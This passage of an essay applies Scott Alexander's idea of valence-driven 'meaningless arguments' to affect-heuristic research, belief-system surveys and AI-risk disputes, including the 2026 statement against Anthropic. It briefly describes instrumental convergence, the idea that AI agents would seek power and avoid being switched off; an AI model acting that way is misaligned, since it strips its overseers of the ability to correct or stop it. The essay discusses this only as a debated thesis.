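In their main experiment, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a paragraph about each technology, which covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated it again. One paragraph described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. Its readers lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all three technologies, when a paragraph changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, moved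 the opposite way 23 percent of the time, and stayed the same in the remaining cases.

This result held up when Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read that a technology's risk (or benefit) was high, and others read that it was low. The two groups' ratings of that quality moved apart by 2.56 points on the ten-point scale. Their ratings of the other quality, which they hadn't read about, moved apart by 1.15 points in the opposite direction. This indirect effect was a little under half the size of the direct one, and far larger than whatever remains of the disgust effect.

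Byrnes accepts the result but doubts the explanation. In *Valence & Beliefs*, he points out that people love talking about whether things are good or bad, and often take other questions to be about that. Someone who asks "Israel is free and democratic, right?" usually wants to know whether you will think better of Israel because of it. Similarly, a person asked how beneficial food preservatives are may take "beneficial" to mean "good overall". She would then correctly lower her answer on learning of a new risk. To the extent that this happens, Byrnes says, the affect heuristic is a miscommunication rather than a heuristic.

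The replication gives this reading some support. If people hear "beneficial" as "good overall" but take "risky" literally, news about risk should change their ratings of benefit, but news about benefit shouldn't change their ratings of risk. Efendic and colleagues found that paragraphs about risk moved the benefit ratings 1.75 points apart, while paragraphs about benefit moved the risk ratings only 0.48 points apart. But people who read that a technology was highly beneficial still lowered their rating of its risk by 0.62 points, which a misreading of "beneficial" can't explain.

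Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may also hear "risky" as "bad". If so, reading that a technology had little benefit should have made it seem riskier, but it didn't. The affect heuristic wrongly predicts the same result. Efendic and colleagues wonder whether news of low benefit arouses too little feeling to matter. They also say that their experiment doesn't show that feeling caused the change. Finucane and colleagues had suggested that people might instead be deliberately weighing risks against benefits and reporting the net result on both scales. Researchers could narrow down these explanations by asking a question that is harder to misunderstand, such as how many deaths a technology causes each year.

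Alexander could accept Byrnes's explanation. People who answer a specific question with an overall verdict are doing what Alexander complains about, even if they have no false beliefs about preservatives. But if Byrnes is right, the feeling changes which question people answer, and there is less reason to think that it distorts their view of the facts.

### Do answers to separate questions move together?

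Alexander's guess that one attitude explains 50 or 75 percent of the variation in people's views on the four disputes over Israel implies a specific correlation between their answers to questions about those disputes. Suppose a general attitude to Israel explains half the variation in the answers to each question, and nothing else connects the questions. Each answer then has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the attitude, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between any two answers is √0.5 × √0.5, or 0.5. If the attitude explains 75 percent of the variation, the correlation between any two answers is 0.75.

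Political scientists have looked for this kind of pattern since the 1960s, though usually across politics as a whole. The classic study is Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). As the political scientist Rapoport explains, Converse correlated people's positions on one issue, such as federal aid to education, with their positions on another, such as federal housing. High correlations, which Converse called "constraint", would suggest that some broader outlook organised people's opinions even if they couldn't put it into words, but the correlations he found were low. According to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, Converse argued that voters tend not to hold consistent opinions across issues or over time.

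This counts most against the top of Alexander's hierarchy, where he expected attitudes to merge into a general factor of politics. It is weaker evidence about Israel, because school funding and housing are less closely related than the wall and the Temple Mount. Survey answers are also noisy. If half the variation in each of two answers came from carelessness or passing mood, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. But people whose answers change between surveys for no clear reason don't seem to be basing them on a strong, settled feeling.

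Americans' political views have become more consistent since Converse wrote. Between 1980 and 2016, their views on social and cultural issues increasingly lined up with their views on economic ones, and people with little political knowledge began to catch up with the well informed in consistency. People who know the most about politics still have the most consistent views. This is some evidence against the idea that a general factor substitutes for knowledge, although knowledgeable people may have had more practice learning which opinions are supposed to go together.

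There is some evidence that people learn which opinions are expected of their side. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the order of survey questions, so that some people were reminded of ideological norms (what liberals or conservatives are expected to think) before they answered questions about policy. Their answers fitted those norms more closely. Some of the consistency in people's views therefore comes from pressure to conform, and high correlations in a survey don't show whether a person has one strong feeling or knows what her side is supposed to say.

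A stronger prediction of the concept network is that changing one attitude will change the attitudes connected to it. Coppock and Green (2022) tested something close to this in survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, and found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions fit together well. This is a problem for Alexander because it suggests that opinions can be correlated without influencing each other.

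It isn't decisive, though, because in Alexander's network an argument about the wall would affect opinions on the Temple Mount mainly through "Israel", and some of the effect could be lost at each step. Suppose each link passes on a fifth of any change. An argument that moved someone's view of the wall by 10 points would then move her feeling about Israel by 2 points and her view of the Temple Mount by 0.4, a change too small for most surveys to detect. The players in Alexander's game instead try to change the feeling about "Israel" itself. A direct test would have to do the same and then ask about all four disputes.

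Alexander's other piece of evidence is public opinion of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, popularly called Obamacare, which expanded health insurance in the United States. He writes that most Americans oppose Obamacare but support each of its components when the description leaves out the word "Obamacare". If he is right, many people dislike the name but support the policies it refers to.

Several readers objected in the comments on Slate Star Codex. One, gattsuru, wrote that the popular parts of the law were popular, but that the unpopular parts were "really really unpopular" and the whole isn't the average of its parts. The article Alexander linked to had little about the individual mandate, which required people to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Randy M added that people can like a general idea and dislike its details. Someone might think a mandate is fair with a small fine but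 cruel if the fine is three times as large. By 2014 parts of the law had also been in force for some time, so people could judge it from experience.

The objection holds even if a majority supports every part of a law. Suppose a law has three parts, each opposed by a different 30 percent of people, who reject the whole law because of that part. Each part has 70 percent support, but 90 percent of people oppose the law, even if none of them has any feelings about its name. To show that the name matters, a pollster would have to ask about the same law under two names. Another commenter, Doug S., recalled reading that polls consistently found more support for "the Affordable Care Act" than for "Obamacare". He didn't identify the polls, but such a gap would be much better evidence for Alexander's account than the popularity of selected parts.

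### Does specific information still persuade?

Experiments on technology suggest that general feelings don't control every specific judgement. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, a paragraph about a technology's risks or benefits had more than twice as much effect on readers' judgement of the quality it discussed as on their judgement of the other, so readers were responding mainly to what the paragraph said. This matters for Alexander's advice to argue about narrow questions, which would be useless if people answered every such question by consulting their general feeling.

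Time to think may also weaken the influence of feeling. In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to chemical plants. Some had about five seconds for each rating, and the others could take as long as they liked. If feeling drives the answers, students who rate a technology as more beneficial than other students do should also rate it as less risky. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure but only −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07.

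There were fewer than 30 students in each group, so the figure for any single item is very uncertain. The link also remained when the researchers compared the ratings that each student gave to different technologies. Those correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that approached but didn't reach statistical significance. Still, the results fit the view that people use an overall impression most when they have little chance to do anything else. That describes someone listening to a political speech better than it describes two people working out how many attacks a wall prevents.

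Coppock and Green's findings support Alexander better here than they did as a test of his network. If a person can change her mind about one issue without changing her related opinions, she can treat that issue as a separate question. A supporter of Israel could accept an argument against the wall without becoming less pro-Israel, and her opponents could persuade her about the wall without first winning the whole argument about Israel.

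But persuading people about food preservatives is easier than persuading them about Israel. Few people consider natural gas part of their identity, and the participants gave their new ratings right after reading, with nobody there to argue back. The paragraphs also carried no party label, so the results don't show how well the same facts would work on someone whose party leader had already taken the other side. In the original experiment, the paragraphs moved the targeted rating in the intended direction 57 percent of the time for natural gas, but 45 percent of the time for nuclear power. The natural gas paragraphs may simply have been more convincing, but students were also more likely to have already heard arguments about nuclear power than about the other two technologies.

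## The idea in arguments about AI risk

Artificial intelligence is a technology, like natural gas, but the people who argue about its risks have formed named camps that hold grudges against each other. Their disputes are therefore likely to include the kind of argument Alexander described. His post doesn't mention AI, but people interested in AI safety have since applied his idea to their own disputes.

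Writers on AI risk don't always use Alexander's name for the idea. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes borrows "meaningless arguments" from the second half of Alexander's title and describes such arguments as "vibes-based". He uses "ethnic tension" only when he cites or quotes Alexander. This is understandable, because most readers would misunderstand the phrase if it were applied to a quarrel between computer scientists.

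### Liking and disliking "alignment"

Byrnes counts his own field, AI alignment, among the broad concepts he has feelings about. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He admits to a "yay" for it, but thinks he should ask whether "alignment" is meant as he defines it or as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defines it.

A company that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests can say it works on alignment, and so can a researcher who wants to control machines far more capable than people. Someone who feels warmly about the word may want to fund either, even if the company's success would do little to help the researcher. Byrnes expects that people who keep asking for specifics will come to feel more neutral about vague concepts and more strongly about particular features of them.

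Alexander also advises anyone who thinks they have made a point against the other side to ask exactly which claim they have refuted. For example, people who fear superintelligent AI can agree that today's chatbots make mistakes, so a sceptic who cites a chatbot's invented court case against them may have refuted something that nobody in the argument believes.

A reader who reviewed Byrnes's post on LessWrong thought its most important use in this field was to help alignment researchers notice their own biases. The reviewer argued that people who dislike "alignment optimism" will tend to dislike any claim associated with it, and that the same goes for "alignment pessimism". The reviewer's example is the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, which often appear on the same side of the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined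 with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as money, power and not being switched off. The reviewer expects that someone who likes one idea will probably like the other, and notes that liking an idea is close to believing it but not the same.

It makes sense to consider the two ideas together because a common argument for AI catastrophe needs both, but a person can accept either one alone. She might think that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and want to do it, which contradicts orthogonality, and still agree that money helps with almost any goal. If she rejects both ideas because they sound like pessimism, she has made the mistake the reviewer describes.

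The reviewer gives no data, and Coppock and Green found in experiments that changing one attitude need not change related ones, which is a reason for caution. A researcher could test the idea by giving people a strong argument against instrumental convergence and then asking whether orthogonality seems less plausible to them. The reviewer thinks that rationalists are partly protected because they like changing their minds, but that they still hate being proved wrong in public. The reviewer fears that the two sides will polarise over time and drift from examining arguments to fighting each other.

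### "Ethics" against "safety"

An older division in the field separates "AI ethics" from "AI safety". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from other researchers who wanted to reduce the harms of AI but thought the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing.

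*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the two stereotypes behind this quarrel. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, sees these as social problems, and dismisses recent excitement about AI as hype. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about human extinction, sees it as a technical problem, and believes the hype.

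Much of their discussion is about how the names carry praise or blame. "Near term" can suggest that people who worry about bias are short-sighted, while "long term" makes the other side sound farsighted. If "safety" refers only to extinction, a wrongful arrest caused by a biased system does not count as a safety problem. "Ethics" is no better as a name for one side, because the duty to protect future generations is also an ethical question.

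Unlike the players in Alexander's game, the two sides have a definite disagreement. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes between them to the factual question of how likely people are to lose control of AI. The safety side generally thinks that people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control, and the ethics side thinks this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Neither difference requires a fight over whether "AI safety" is good. Both sides believe that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

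The paper also records a reply from the safety side that closely resembles Alexander's advice. Some critics use the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of movements, including rationalism, effective altruism and transhumanism, and argue that a bad ideology at its core discredits work on AI catastrophe. Defenders answer that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile regardless of its proponents' other beliefs. Even if a critic is right about transhumanism, that does not settle whether people will lose control of AI.

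### "Doomer"

Alexander's method can be applied to two newer targets, the label "doomer" and the charge that the AI company Anthropic is not safe. These applications are illustrations, not Alexander's own. "Doomer" lowers the standing of people who worry about AI, while the charge against Anthropic lowers the standing of a company that says it shares the worry.

"Doomer" is a usually mocking name for someone who thinks that AI may well cause a catastrophe. The label makes the belief sound like a gloomy temperament, so a listener can dismiss the person without considering the reasons. The underlying disagreement includes questions of fact, such as how likely AI is to kill everyone, by when, and whether current methods of controlling AI work on systems more capable than the ones researchers tested them on. It also includes questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for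 better medicine, and questions of policy, such as whether governments should require a pause.

People in this debate often state their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Rationalists already valued this kind of numerical precision, but Alexander also wanted people to separate different questions, and a p(doom) doesn't always do that. Two people can both say 20 percent when one means human extinction by 2040 and the other includes a permanent dictatorship at any time in the future.

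Even a well-defined probability of extinction doesn't settle whether a policy is worth supporting. Suppose one person thinks the chance of extinction is 50 percent, but that a six-month pause would remove only a hundredth of that risk. Another thinks the chance is 5 percent, but that the pause would remove a tenth of it. Only the first is likely to be called a "doomer", but both expect the pause to lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. If they agree about the pause's downsides and about how bad extinction would be, they should support it equally.

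People who fear AI also have harsh names for their opponents. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post, criticizes some activists for making conflict more likely by telling groups that they are enemies. Its main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI extinction risk, who publicly told Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The post's author doubts this, and fears that groups who expect to have to destroy each other will stop looking for an agreement.

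The author uses "bad vibe" to mean a raised expectation that others are acting in bad faith. This expectation is partly a belief about facts, so it can be correct. One commenter argued that people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity are enemies, whatever anyone calls them. Another answered that you can try to stop what someone is doing without telling them they are an evil kind of person, since telling them so might encourage them to act like one. A third disliked calling people "evil" when they only assess the risk differently, and thought it drove away AI researchers who might otherwise have changed their minds. Alexander would predict this once a belief about risk has come to mark a group, because its members then hear an argument against their work as an attack on themselves.

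Avoiding such talk can make a discussion less precise, however. A commenter pointed to the hostility between Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Some plans for governing AI assume that the leaders of rival companies can cooperate, so anyone judging those plans needs to know how badly these two get on.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November and that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion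 from investors.

The list of signers would have been hard to imagine in 2023. That year the Center published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". CIO Dive reported that Altman and Amodei signed it. The 2026 statement is directed against Amodei's company, and its signers come from both sides of the old division between ethics and safety. They include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long concerned with extinction risk, and Émile Torres, who is listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". Guillaume Verdon also signed, although he founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

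The camps remain separate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also thinks that Anthropic has always fallen short on safety, but she says it worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm that chatbots can do now. Soares's complaint is nearly the reverse, so Anthropic could satisfy Khlaaf and still look unsafe to him.

"Not a safe AI company" is therefore a vague verdict, but the organisers gave specific grounds for it. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three:

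- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, by dropping its unilateral promises to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

These are mostly factual claims, which a reader can check by comparing the company's warnings with what it tells investors, and the old version of the policy with the new one. The signers also write that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which adds more blame than information.

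Lobbying is harder to judge, but one case is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was also critical, but judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Critics who share a low opinion of the bill can still disagree about what is in it, and they can settle that by comparing the provisions.

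Anthropic had answered some of this criticism a month before the statement. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are showing what they would accept. The company also said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). After the statement, Amodei again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier AI company (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Those rules would bind Anthropic too, but they could still be self-serving if its competitors found them more expensive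 to follow.

The verdict also doesn't specify which companies Anthropic is less safe than. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, but that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well and were racing because they believed no rival would be as careful. Other companies have weakened their promises too, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company and profits from the reputation. That complaint is about the gap between Anthropic's image and its conduct. It doesn't imply that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI, though someone who sees only the headline could easily think so.

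People could agree on every fact about Anthropic, including that it is more careful than its rivals, and still disagree about whether that justifies what it does. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force the choice. Mowshowitz thinks that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, and that opinions of Anthropic depend on what people think would be sufficient.

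The signers propose very little policy. "Reject" could mean that investors should refuse to buy the shares, that Congress should ignore the draft bill, or that governments should stop all companies from building self-improving AI. This vagueness probably made the coalition possible, since Verdon was unlikely to sign a demand for a pause and Soares was unlikely to sign one for faster development. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, acknowledged that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

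Broad wording had already helped the Center in 2023. It explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that a short text could help people voice their concerns and show publicly how many experts shared them. The 2026 statement benefited in a similar way, and its varied signers make it harder to dismiss as the work of one tribe. Bristow and colleagues call people who support a view from outside the group that usually holds it "surprising validators," and think they help groups understand each other. But agreement between rivals is strongest as evidence when they agree for the same reason. If one signer objects that Anthropic is moving too fast and another that it wants rules that would slow its competitors, a legislator who trusts both still doesn't know whether to restrain the company or help those competitors catch up.
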